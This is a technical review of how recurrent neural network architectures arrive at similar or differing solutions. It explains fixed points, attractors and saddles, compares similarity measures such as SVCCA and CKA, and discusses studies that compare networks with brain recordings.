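# Universality and individuality in the solutions learned by different recurrent network architectures

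## What is a solution in a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence, such as speech, text or the movements of a limb, one step at a time. Between steps it carries a vector of numbers, called its state, which is its only record of earlier steps. Its connection strengths, called weights, usually start out random, and training changes them little by little until the outputs match the targets on a set of examples.

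Training determines what a network does on the training examples, but not how it does it. Sussillo and Barak (2012) addressed this gap in *Opening the Black Box* by proposing a method for looking inside trained recurrent networks. Most of the terms below come from their work or from the older mathematics they borrowed. Universality is the claim that networks trained on the same task arrive at the same internal procedure, and individuality is whatever still varies between them. Both terms depend on what counts as "the same", and researchers have used at least four standards: the same weights, the same geometry of activity, the same arrangement of fixed points, and the same behaviour.

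### The update rule

One definition covers every network discussed here. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, who compared thousands of networks of four designs, write it as

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

where t counts the steps, x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state after that step, and F is the update rule, which stays the same throughout. A readout, usually a weighted sum of the entries of the state, gives the output.

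In the plainest design, the vanilla RNN, the rule is

h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

W and U are matrices of weights, and b is a vector of constants. The nonlinear function f acts on each entry separately. It is often tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range between −1 and 1, or the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A vanilla RNN recomputes its whole state at every step, so any information it keeps must pass through W and f each time. Gated networks can avoid this by using gates, which are factors between 0 and 1 computed at each step from the current state and input. The update-gate RNN (UGRNN) computes a candidate state much as a vanilla RNN would, then blends it with the old state in proportions set by one gate per unit. When a gate is close to 1, its unit roughly keeps its old value. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds a second gate that scales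 the old state before it enters the candidate. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a separate memory cell alongside its ordinary state, with gates that control how much of the cell to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the cell to pass to the ordinary state.

None of that is necessary for seeing what a solution looks like. A vanilla network with a single unit will do:

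h_t = tanh(2 h_{t-1})

### Fixed points and what happens near them

If the state starts at 0.1, applying the rule repeatedly takes it to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, where it stays. A sequence of states like this is called a trajectory. Starting at −0.1 gives the same values with the signs reversed, so the state settles at −0.96.

A fixed point is a state that the update rule maps to itself. For this rule, the fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0 and about ±0.96. They differ in what happens to nearby states. One step multiplies a small displacement from a fixed point h by the slope of the update rule there, which is 2(1 − h²). At 0 the slope is 2, so a displacement of 0.01 grows to about 0.02, then about 0.04, and the state moves away. This makes 0 an unstable fixed point. At the other two the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks by more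 than four fifths at every step. These two are attractors, states to which nearby states return.

Two attractors with an unstable point between them can store one bit. With an input x_t, the rule becomes h_t = tanh(2 h_{t-1} + 3 x_t), where x is zero except for an occasional pulse of +1 or −1. If the state is resting at −0.96, a pulse of +1 moves it to 0.80, and with no further input it climbs through 0.92 and 0.95 to the upper attractor. The sign of the state then matches the sign of the last pulse for as long as the network runs. A little noise does not erase this memory, because deviations shrink quickly near each attractor.

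With more than one unit, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every entry of the new state with respect to every entry of the old one. Its eigenvalues play the same role as the slopes 2 and 0.17 above. Each eigenvalue has a corresponding direction in the space of states, and each step multiplies a small displacement in that direction by the eigenvalue. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue's size is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and persists if it is very near 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the displacement rotate.

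Two copies of the one-unit network, side by side and unconnected, have nine fixed points, because each unit has three. Four are attractors, one for each setting of two bits. The point where both units are zero repels in every direction. The other four are saddles, which the one-unit network doesn't have. At the state (0.96, 0), for example, the eigenvalues are 0.17 and 2, so the point attracts along one direction and repels along the other. Each saddle lies on the border between the basins of two attractors, and trajectories that pass near it go to one side or the other.

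Sussillo and Barak also found attractors and saddles in a network that was trained rather than designed by hand. They trained 1,000 units on the three-bit flip-flop, a task in which each of three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input channel. The trained network had 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits, and the rest were saddles, sixteen with one unstable direction and two with four. As the researchers made an input pulse stronger, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the next memory. Three copies of the one-unit network would also have eight attractors, but they would have 27 fixed points in all, and only twelve with one unstable direction, one for each edge of a cube. So even when a task almost determines the attractors, the other fixed points can vary somewhat.

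Fixed points can also form a continuous line, called a line attractor. For example, a unit that adds up its inputs, h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t, keeps whatever state it is in when the input is zero, so every state is a fixed point. The eigenvalue along the line is exactly 1, and position along it can store a graded quantity such as a running total. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the network repeats. If the 2 in the one-unit rule is changed to −2, the state ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96, a limit cycle with only two states.

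Fixed points also depend on the input. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, a study of networks trained on many tasks, treats each period of constant input as a separate dynamical system with its own fixed points. In the one-unit network, adding a constant 0.5 inside the tanh, as a steady input would, moves the lower attractor from −0.96 to about −0.80. Adding 0.54 instead removes that attractor and leaves a single fixed point near the top of the range. A state that starts at −0.96 still moves towards it slowly at first. Around −0.71 each step moves the state by less than 0.004, and it takes about forty steps to get past zero.

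The region around −0.71 is a slow point, or approximate fixed point. On a ten-step task it would work as a memory just as well as a true attractor. Sussillo and Barak argue that slow points deserve the same attention as exact ones, partly because few real tasks require infinite memory and partly because noise can make the two indistinguishable. They also trained a network to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires holding two graded numbers. The trained network had a flat sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. States on the sheet drifted slowly. The researchers followed the drift for 1,000 seconds of simulated time, whereas the network normally took about 30 seconds to process a new input.

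Finding such points in a large network takes a numerical search. Running a network forward leads to attractors and running it backward leads to repellers, but neither leads to saddles. Sussillo and Barak therefore define a quantity q, half the squared speed of the state, and minimise it from many starting states that the network visits while doing its task. A point where q is zero is a fixed point, and one where q is small but not zero is a slow point. Researchers then approximate the network near each point with the linear system that the Jacobian describes. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies this step with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which says that close to a fixed point with no eigenvalue of size exactly 1, the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. The theorem does not cover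 line attractors, since they have such an eigenvalue. This does not seem to have caused much trouble in practice, but it means that the linear analysis of line attractors, one of the structures researchers care about most, rests more on experience than on proof.

### Four senses of "the same solution"

Sameness of weights is the strictest standard and, taken literally, close to useless, because renumbering a network's units changes all its weight matrices and nothing else. With tanh units, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the outputs unchanged. In the one-bit network, for example, an input weight of −3 with a reversed readout gives exactly the same outputs. Albertini and Sontag's *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* proves for continuous-time recurrent networks that, under weak conditions, the input-output behaviour determines the weights, apart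 from reordering and sign reversals. The theorem applies to networks that agree exactly on every possible input, but trained networks agree only approximately, on the inputs that the task supplies, so their weights can still differ in many other ways.

Linear networks have even more freedom in their hidden states, because the readout can undo any invertible change of coordinates in the hidden layer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the consequences for two-layer linear networks without recurrence. Because the coordinates are nearly unconstrained, they could choose weights that solved their task perfectly while the hidden states for the different items traced the outline of an elephant. Networks with identical hidden states can also compute different functions.

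The second standard is representational geometry, the arrangement of a network's states for a given set of inputs. Researchers compare two networks by aligning their states, for instance by rotation and rescaling, and measuring the remaining mismatch. Geometry can vary while the fixed points keep their roles. In the two-bit network, for example, the four attractors sit at the corners of a square. Suppose we add a third unit that receives the sum of the first two through a tanh and sends nothing back. It settles near 0.96 when both bits are +1, near −0.96 when both are −1, and at zero when they differ. This moves two opposite corners apart and turns the square into a diamond, which no rotation or rescaling can turn back into a square. Under an alignment method that also allows stretching along one axis, the two shapes would be equivalent, so the result depends partly on the method. The third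 unit adds no fixed points or unstable directions, so the memories, saddles and transitions remain as before.

The third standard compares fixed-point topology, meaning how many fixed points there are, how stable each one is, and which ones trajectories connect, regardless of positions and distances. By this standard the square and the diamond are one solution. Replacing the 2 in the one-bit network with 0.95 changes the topology. The rule h_t = tanh(0.95 h_{t-1} + 3 x_t) has a single fixed point, an attractor at zero. After a pulse of +1 the state starts near 1 and decays to 0.27 after ten steps. Its sign is still correct, so a readout that reports the sign gives the same answers as the one-bit network on any task with delays of ten steps. The two networks still differ in topology, because the one-bit network stores the bit in an attractor and this one gradually loses it.

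Trained networks differ in this way too. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained a network of two units, with four recurrent weights, from 10,000 random starting points to move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten time units. Some networks developed a stable fixed point near the target, some a limit cycle passing close to it, and others a transient that passed through the target at the right time and then decayed to zero. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) found a similar split on memory tasks by changing what they penalised. When large weights were penalised, tanh networks that had to recall a stimulus of +1 or −1 stored it in separate stable fixed points. When large activity was penalised strongly enough, those fixed points disappeared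 and the networks stored the stimulus in a coordinated transient instead.

Two networks can even produce outputs that trace the same shape while their underlying dynamics differ in stability. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks trained under a penalty for resembling earlier solutions, on a task that required the output to move among the corners of a cube. One alternative solution had a fixed point at every corner, as a standard network would, but none of these fixed points was attracting. Another had no fixed points that stabilised the corners.

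That leaves behaviour, the loosest of the four standards and the only one that training enforces directly. Whether two networks behave the same depends on the inputs used to compare them. The leaky network and the one-bit network match at a delay of ten steps, but at a delay of a hundred the leaky state has shrunk to 0.002, and slight noise will decide its sign. An out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs outside the training range, can therefore separate networks that match on the training examples. Networks with the same recurrent weight and topology can also behave differently. If the input weight of the one-bit network is cut from 3 to 1, its fixed points without input stay the same, but a pulse of +1 now lifts a stored −0.96 only to −0.72, from where it sinks back, so a single pulse can no longer update the memory.

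Changes in training conditions can also make networks more alike by one standard and less alike by another. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) measures the spread of solutions among networks that do a task equally well, and finds that a harder task makes their dynamics more alike and their weights less so. A claim that the networks became more universal therefore has to specify whether it is about dynamics or weights, and the right level probably depends on the purpose of the comparison.

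### Why the question arose

The question came up in neuroscience because of task-driven modelling, in which researchers train a recurrent network on a copy of a laboratory task, such as reaching for a target, and compare its internal activity with recordings from an animal doing the same thing. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, contrasts this with data-driven modelling, which fits the network to the recordings themselves. The activity of task-driven networks often resembles the recordings, even though a tanh unit has little in common with a neuron.

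Maheswaranathan and colleagues explain that what we can learn from the resemblance between a network and a brain depends on what varies between networks. If some property of the dynamics differs between architectures, finding it in both a brain and one kind of network is evidence about how the brain circuit is built. If every network that solves the task has the property, we should expect the brain to have it too, so we learn something about the task from a match but very little about the circuit.

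Recordings may also fit several mechanisms at once. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to activity from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to integrate one kind of sensory evidence and ignore another. A model whose recurrent dynamics changed with the context did as well as one whose inputs changed. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats on a task of this type, with sound pulses that differed in location and pitch, and worked out the full range of possible mechanisms, assuming that a line attractor holds the accumulated evidence. A thousand networks trained by the usual method clustered in one corner of that range. By setting up networks directly, the researchers could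 build working solutions anywhere in it, with averaged activity qualitatively like the rats'. The rats were spread out within the range, though all did the task well.

This result is also awkward for the four standards. Every mechanism in that range has a line attractor, so counting fixed points would not distinguish them, and neither would measuring performance. They differ in how an input pulse pushes the state and how the state then relaxes back onto the line.

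Topology is also hard to establish in a brain. Researchers can search an artificial network for fixed points, but in an animal they can observe only the trajectories it happens to produce. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, which compares monkeys with trained networks, acknowledges that the recordings are compatible with a line attractor but do not demonstrate one. Turner and colleagues therefore restrict their working definition of a solution to what an experimenter could measure, namely activity during the task and responses to unexpected stimuli.

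Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, have a more practical reason to care whether networks trained on the same task share a solution. If they do, an explanation of one carries over to the others; otherwise each needs its own. In an encouraging early example from outside neuroscience, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) mainly analyses an LSTM trained to judge whether Yelp reviews were favourable, finds a line attractor, and reports similar results for the other architectures and datasets it covers.

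Later work shows that the method can be insufficient. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained vanilla networks on random input to imitate a process that jumps unpredictably between a few discrete states. Without input, the activity of every trained network collapsed to a single fixed point. This is the same topology as the leaky one-unit network, although one might expect an attractor for each state. The jumping appeared only when noise drove the activity around a closed orbit.

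## How much does the geometry of activity differ between architectures?

To find out which parts of a solution depend on the architecture, researchers need many networks that differ in design but do the same task about equally well. Maheswaranathan and colleagues produced such a collection by combining four architectures (vanilla, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions f (tanh and the rectifier, or ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, for a total of 96 configurations. The gates kept their own S-shaped function throughout, so a tanh GRU and a ReLU GRU differ only in how they compute the candidate state.

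For each configuration, the researchers ran a random search over training settings such as the learning rate and kept the settings that worked best on validation data. They then used those settings to train 30 networks from different random seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task. They excluded the ReLU LSTMs on one task because these did not train well. All the other networks reached a low error. The 30 networks of a configuration share their training settings, so if GRUs tend to need a higher learning rate than vanilla networks, for example, some of the difference between them may come from the learning rate.

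The three tasks came from earlier neuroscience work. The first is the 3-bit flip-flop that Sussillo and Barak used, with 100-step trials and a 5% chance of a flip at each step. In the second, the network receives a constant number between 0 and 1 and must produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on it. One cycle takes 100 steps at the lowest frequency and 20 at the highest, and a trial lasts 500 steps. The ReLU LSTMs failed on this task. The third is context-dependent integration, the kind of problem that the monkeys and rats in the previous section had to solve. The network receives two streams of noisy numbers and must report the running total of the relevant one over 30 steps.

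### Scoring the similarity of two networks

Unit 17 in one trained network doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another, and one network may have four times as many units as the other. To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same inputs and record each network's states in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. They then need to score how similar the two tables are, even though the columns don't correspond.

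Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which works as follows.

1. For each network, find the principal components, which are the directions in which the states vary most. Keep the largest ones until together they cover a chosen share of the variance. Raghu and colleagues generally took 99%, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues about 95%.
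2. Form one weighted sum of the first network's components and one of the second network's, and choose the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Write down the correlation. Repeat with new sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until one network runs out of components.
3. Average the correlations.

An average of 1 means that a linear map can match the retained states of the two networks exactly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used 1 minus the average as the distance between two networks. The first step discards the smallest directions because many of them are mostly noise and the correlations ignore a direction's size. In one test, Raghu and colleagues restricted a 512-unit layer of an image classifier to 25 well-chosen directions, and the classifier kept nearly all its accuracy.

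The alternative is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. It starts from pairs of inputs. For each network, one computes how similar its states are for every pair of inputs, and the score then measures how well the two sets of pairwise similarities agree. In the linear version this comes down to

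CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the two tables after subtracting each column's mean, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that it resembles the correlation method with each direction weighted by its variance, so large directions dominate.

SVCCA and CKA scores don't change if we rotate or reflect a network's states, renumber its units or multiply every state by the same constant. SVCCA also stays the same under any other invertible linear map, provided that its first step keeps the same directions, while CKA falls when one direction grows relative to another. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should fall in that case, because gradient descent is sensitive to scale and networks that start from different seeds tend to agree on their largest directions. They also prove that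 a score that no invertible linear map can change cannot distinguish between two networks if each has as many independent directions as there are test inputs. They trained ten identical image classifiers and, for each layer of one, looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, and SVCCA did so 15.1% of the time at best. On transformers, all the methods they tried did reasonably well.

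A small example shows what these scores can miss. Suppose three networks must each store two independent bits. Network A stores the first bit as +1 or −1 on one unit and the second bit the same way on another, so its four memory states form a square. In network B, the second unit only reaches ±0.2, so the states form a thin rectangle, and the readout compensates by multiplying that unit by five. Network C has the same first unit, but its second unit jumps between +0.2 and −0.2 at random, independently of the second bit, so C can't do the task.

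SVCCA gives A and B a score of 1, which seems right because B is only a stretched copy of A. CKA gives them 0.73. For B and C, SVCCA with a threshold of 95% also gives 1, because the first unit accounts for 96% of the variance in each network and SVCCA keeps only that direction, which is perfectly correlated between the two. CKA gives B and C 0.998. By CKA, then, A and B, which both work, are much less alike than B and C, even though C has lost a bit. Raising the SVCCA threshold to 99% brings the second unit back into the comparison and lowers the score for B and C to 0.5, so the score depends on a setting that usually appears in a methods paragraph.

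Curvature causes a different problem, because both scores compare positions in the space of states and allow only linear adjustments. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare a flat sheet of states with the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Distances along the sheet are the same in both cases, yet CKA rates the two sheets as very different. Their proposed score uses distances along the sheet instead.

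### What the maps show

The 2,880 networks form more than four million pairs, too many to examine one by one, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues mapped the distances with multidimensional scaling. This method places each network as a point on a plane so that the distances between points match the measured distances as closely as possible. The axes have no meaning, and the match is rarely perfect. For example, three networks at equal distances from one another fit on a plane as the corners of a triangle, but four points on a plane can't all be equally far apart, so the method has to distort some of the distances between four such networks.

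Each task has two maps, one of the tanh networks of all four architectures and one of the vanilla networks with both activation functions. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture on the first map and by activation function on the second, even though each cluster mixed networks of three sizes and four regularisation strengths.

On the flip-flop task, the difference is barely visible. In three-dimensional projections of the states, the trajectories in every architecture roughly traced the corners of a cube. SVCCA would score any two such cubes as identical, so the distances between architectures presumably come from the paths between the corners or from directions outside the three that the cube occupies. On the sine task, the networks also shared a layout, with a roughly circular orbit for each frequency and the circles stacked along a third direction, but SVCCA still separated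 the architectures. The differences were obvious from the projections alone only on the integration task.

CKA produced the same kind of clusters as SVCCA on every task. Their agreement is informative because the two measures have different weaknesses. Uneven stretching of the activity cannot alone explain the clusters under SVCCA, and directions with little variance can hardly explain those under CKA. The same networks looked much more alike when the researchers compared their fixed points.

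The size of the differences is harder to judge. The study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues presents them as maps, with almost no numbers, and one of its conference referees called this evidence "qualitative only" and asked for a summary measure. A map can show that GRUs lie apart from vanilla networks, but not whether the gap is twice the spread among GRUs or ten times. The same referee remarked that the vanilla network is a special case of the gated ones. For example, a UGRNN whose gates always replace the old state is exactly a vanilla network. So the clusters probably reflect which solutions training reaches most easily in each design, and are weak evidence of which solutions each design permits.

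This study's definition of an LSTM's state could also push LSTMs away from the other architectures on a map. The state joins the memory cell and the output, so an LSTM with 128 units has a state of 256 numbers, twice as many as a GRU with 128 units. The output half is a gated, squashed copy of the cell half. The cell can also accumulate values well beyond 1, whereas the state of a tanh vanilla network always lies between −1 and 1. A comparison that used only the outputs might place LSTMs elsewhere.

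At least one study found no separation between gated architectures. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, a 2026 study of sequence prediction, covers 60 LSTMs and GRUs with one or two layers and 16 to 256 units. Under a CKA-type score, the hidden states of all of them fell into "essentially one form". This result is compatible with the 2019 maps, because the study included no vanilla networks and CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions. But it suggests that the distance between a GRU and an LSTM depends a good deal on the task.

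### Why the activation function matters so much

The effect of the activation function has better support. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained vanilla-type networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units on three tasks, 100 networks of each kind, and analysed the best 50. They measured the distance between two networks as the error left after Procrustes alignment, which rotates one network's trajectories onto the other's without stretching them unevenly. On each task, networks with different activation functions formed separate clusters, and tanh networks were the furthest from the rest. In a task that required a choice based on one of two stimuli, the states of ReLU and sigmoid networks stayed near the origin while only the context signal was on, and spread out when the stimuli arrived. The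 states of tanh networks separated as soon as the context signal came on, and their trajectories formed two sheets, one per context.

Tolmachev and Engel found some of this difference in randomly initialised networks, and training made it larger. A possible reason for the growth comes from *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024), which studied networks with a single hidden layer and no recurrence. In the simplest task, the networks sorted four clusters of inputs into two classes. The hidden states of tanh networks came to reflect the two classes and little else, while those of ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the inputs.

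Their explanation is based on the slope of the activation function, because gradient descent changes a unit's input weights in proportion to that slope. A ReLU unit has zero slope below its threshold, so it learns only from inputs that already activate it, and its random initial preferences grow stronger. A tanh unit is steepest near zero, so it learns most from inputs that do not yet activate it strongly, which evens out its responses within a class. The researchers could also decode groupings of the inputs that the task did not require, with accuracy that rose during training in ReLU networks and fell in tanh networks. This account leaves out complications that recurrence adds, but the slopes of recurrent ReLU and tanh units differ in the same way.

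### Untrained networks and comparisons with the brain

If the activation function shapes the geometry even in a random network, a similarity score may reflect that function more than what the network has learned. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested this on the integration task by adding untrained vanilla networks and giving every network the same inputs. On the resulting map of SVCCA similarity, trained and untrained ReLU networks lay closer to each other, on average, than to the tanh networks, even though the untrained networks cannot do the task and the trained tanh networks can.

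In an example from Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the average correlation between a trained tanh network and a trained ReLU network was 0.72. The trained tanh network's correlations with two untrained networks, one tanh and one ReLU, were about 0.8. If the trained tanh network were an animal's brain and the other three were candidate models of it, ranking the candidates by correlation would put both untrained networks ahead of the trained ReLU network, the only candidate that performs the task.

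This is a single demonstration, with vanilla networks on one task, and a referee asked whether the effect held for other configurations. The gap between 0.72 and 0.8 is also not very large. Still, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino report a related problem: common similarity scores rate two kinds of deep network as highly similar although they learned in regimes that lead to different computations. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, published in 2024, adjusts synthetic data until its score against a target dataset is as high as possible. The data first took on the target's single largest direction, and the smaller directions came much later under CKA than under Procrustes alignment. High scores did not guarantee that the task-relevant information was present in the form found in the neural recordings, and CKA was among the worst measures in this respect.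 The score fails in the same way for networks B and C above, because the lost bit sits in a direction that hardly affects it.

Comparing networks with neural recordings is difficult because the similarity score reflects several causes at once. Neurons and ReLU units cannot have negative firing rates, but tanh units can, so a ReLU network might match a recording better than a tanh network for reasons that have little to do with how the animal solves the task. The higher score would help someone infer which activation function resembles a neuron's response, one of the inferences Maheswaranathan and colleagues had in mind, but it would mislead someone who took it as evidence that the network and the brain share an algorithm. The simplest check is to score untrained networks with the same architecture and activation function alongside the trained ones, and to interpret a match with the recordings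 only to the extent that training improved it. Scores that compare how activity changes over time, such as dynamical similarity analysis, measure a different property but would need the same check.

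## Which dynamical features do the architectures share?

When Maheswaranathan and colleagues mapped the networks by their geometry, each architecture occupied its own region. Most of the differences between architectures disappeared when they compared the same networks by their dynamics: how many fixed points each network had, how stable these were, and where the state went when it left them. How informative this agreement is depends on the task, because on some tasks almost any working network would have matched the others on these features.

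### Searching for the points

Fixed points depend on the input, so the researchers had to choose which inputs to hold constant. They kept the frequency command in the sine task and the context signal in the integration task, because these set the conditions of a trial. They set to zero the inputs that change during a trial, which are the pulses in the flip-flop task and the noisy streams in the integration task. A flip-flop network therefore has one set of fixed points, an integration network has one set per context, and a sine network has one set per frequency.

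The search then minimises the speed measure q, whose exact form varies slightly between studies. For an input of zero, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* defines it as

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of entries in the state and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. After many runs from different starting states, the researcher throws out the end points where q is still too large and merges those that lie almost on top of one another.

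Studies carry out these steps differently. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started the search from 10,000 states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six starting states for each of its networks' two rhythms: the average activity during that rhythm and five slightly shifted copies. It accepted a point only if q was below 10⁻¹⁰. That study doesn't divide by N, so its threshold means that the state moves by less than 0.00001 per step. Under the definition above, the same threshold would let the state of a 256-unit network move by up to 0.00016 per step.

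Most of the points that such searches find are probably slow rather than truly fixed. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) explains that a fixed point holds a state for an infinite time, but training exposes a network only to a finite time. A slow point is useful only if it is slow enough for the linear approximation around it to work. The 2020 sentiment study therefore requires the drift there to be much smaller than the movement that the Jacobian predicts for typical displacements. For example, the one-unit network with a steady input has a slow point near −0.71, where the drift is about 0.004 per step and the slope is close to 1. For a displacement of 0.1, the linear part is about 25 times as large as the drift, but for a displacement of 0.005, the two are nearly equal and the approximation is of little use.

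Looking only for the most stable points can also be misleading. The navigation study let its networks settle and checked whether the resulting states still encoded the simulated agent's position. The accuracy of the encoded position began to fall after about 25 steps, because the states were drifting away from the slow points that held the memory and towards a few true fixed points unrelated to that memory.

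### The flip-flop task as a graph

On the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues show a representative network with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. The three unconnected copies of the one-unit network, one for each bit, illustrate this structure in idealised form, with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points. A unit is unstable only at 0, so the number of unstable directions at a fixed point is the number of units at 0. There are 8 points with no unit at 0, 3 × 4 = 12 with one, 3 × 2 = 6 with two, and 1 with all three. These points lie as follows on a cube with the stored memories at its corners.

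| Place on the cube | Number of points | Unstable directions | Where a slightly displaced state ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 8 | 0 | The same corner |
| Middle of an edge | 12 | 1 | Either end of the edge, half the time each |
| Centre of a face | 6 | 2 | Any of the face's four corners, a quarter of the time each |
| Centre of the cube | 1 | 3 | Any of the eight corners, an eighth of the time each |

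The last column shows what the researchers measured in the trained networks. They placed the state a small distance from a fixed point, ran the network, and recorded which fixed point it reached. They did this 100 times for every fixed point and turned the counts into probabilities. These probabilities define a directed graph in which each node is a fixed point and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one point to another. A stable point has a single arrow, back to itself. Every unstable point in the trained networks had at least two outgoing arrows, leading to nearby stable points.

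A computer stores this graph as a matrix with one row and one column per fixed point. For the ideal network, the matrix has 729 entries, of which 64 are nonzero: 8 for the corners, 24 for the edges, 24 for the faces and 8 for the centre.

Comparing two networks requires knowing which row of one matrix corresponds to which row of the other. Trying every matching is infeasible, since 27 points can be ordered in about 10²⁸ ways, so the researchers sorted the fixed points by the network's output at each one, using the first output, then the second, then the third. In the ideal network, (−, −, −) comes first, (−, −, 0) second, and so on up to (+, +, +). In a trained network, the first outputs of two points are never exactly equal, so this sort only works on rounded outputs. The distance between two networks is then the Euclidean distance between their matrices, the square root of the summed squared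 differences between entries.

By design, the matrix does not depend on how far apart the memories are, how the paths between them bend or how fast the network runs, provided that the same points still lead to the same places. Near a saddle with one unstable direction, a flat boundary separates the states that go one way from those that go the other, so a small random displacement lands on each side with probability one half, whatever the network's geometry. The twelve edge points can therefore differ between networks only in which corners they lead to.

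On the resulting maps, the networks no longer clustered by architecture or activation function. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that all the architectures converge to very similar solutions on this task.

A map without clusters shows that the variation between networks isn't organised by architecture, but very different networks could also give such a map if every architecture was equally varied. The size of the distances would settle this. With only 100 trials per point, two perfect copies of the ideal network would be about 0.48 apart because of chance in the counts. Sending a single edge saddle to one wrong corner would by itself produce a distance of about 0.71, or about 0.85 when combined with the chance variation. Typical distances near 0.5 would therefore mean that the networks agreed as closely as the method can detect, and typical distances of 2 or 3 would mean that they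 did not. The study gives the maps but not the distances.

### The networks that were left out

Matrices of different sizes cannot be subtracted from one another, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, less than 10% of the population. Their comparison of topology therefore excludes differences in the number of fixed points, which is the first thing it should compare.

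If fewer than 10% of the networks were discarded for having an unusual number of fixed points, more than 90% had the same number, across different gates, activation functions and sizes. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for universality in the study, although it appears only in a footnote. But the 2,880 networks include 360 for each pairing of an architecture with an activation function, so the discarded networks could include most of the networks of one pairing. Without a breakdown, we can't tell whether the exceptions were spread across designs or whether one design often found a different solution.

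An unusual number of fixed points can also result from an error in the search. Lefschetz's fixed-point theorem gives a partial check for networks whose states stay within fixed bounds, such as tanh networks. Each fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions (stable points have zero) and −1 if it has an odd number. The total must be 1, provided that no point is exactly on the border between stable and unstable. In networks that run in discrete steps, unstable directions along which the state jumps from one side of the point to the other are not counted. The ideal network passes, since 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1.

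The 26 points that Sussillo and Barak found in their flip-flop network fail this test, because 8 − 16 + 2 = −6 rather than 1. The list must lack at least seven points or include some slow points that are not truly fixed. Part of the difference between their network and the ideal one may therefore come from the search for fixed points. The same could be true of some networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded, so the real agreement may have been higher than 90%. But a search that tends to miss the same kind of point in every network would also produce agreement, and we could not detect this from the count alone.

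### One fixed point per rhythm

The sine task needs a different structure because the network's state has to keep moving. For each input frequency, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a single fixed point in the middle of the state's circular orbit. The Jacobian at this point had one pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude slightly above 1.

Each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the magnitude of these eigenvalues and rotates the displacement by their angle. The slowest rhythm in the task requires a rotation of 3.6 degrees per step, and the fastest requires 18 degrees.

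Two tanh units with an unstable fixed point can produce a steady rhythm. Suppose the state follows h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1}), where the weight matrix W rotates it by 18 degrees and stretches it by 5%. The only relevant fixed point is the origin. A state that starts 0.01 away spirals outwards, at first growing by 5% per step. Tanh squashes larger states more, and after roughly a hundred steps the squashing cancels the stretching. The state then circles the origin at a distance of about 0.4, with a period of about 20 steps. The instability starts and sustains the rhythm, and the nonlinearity sets its size.

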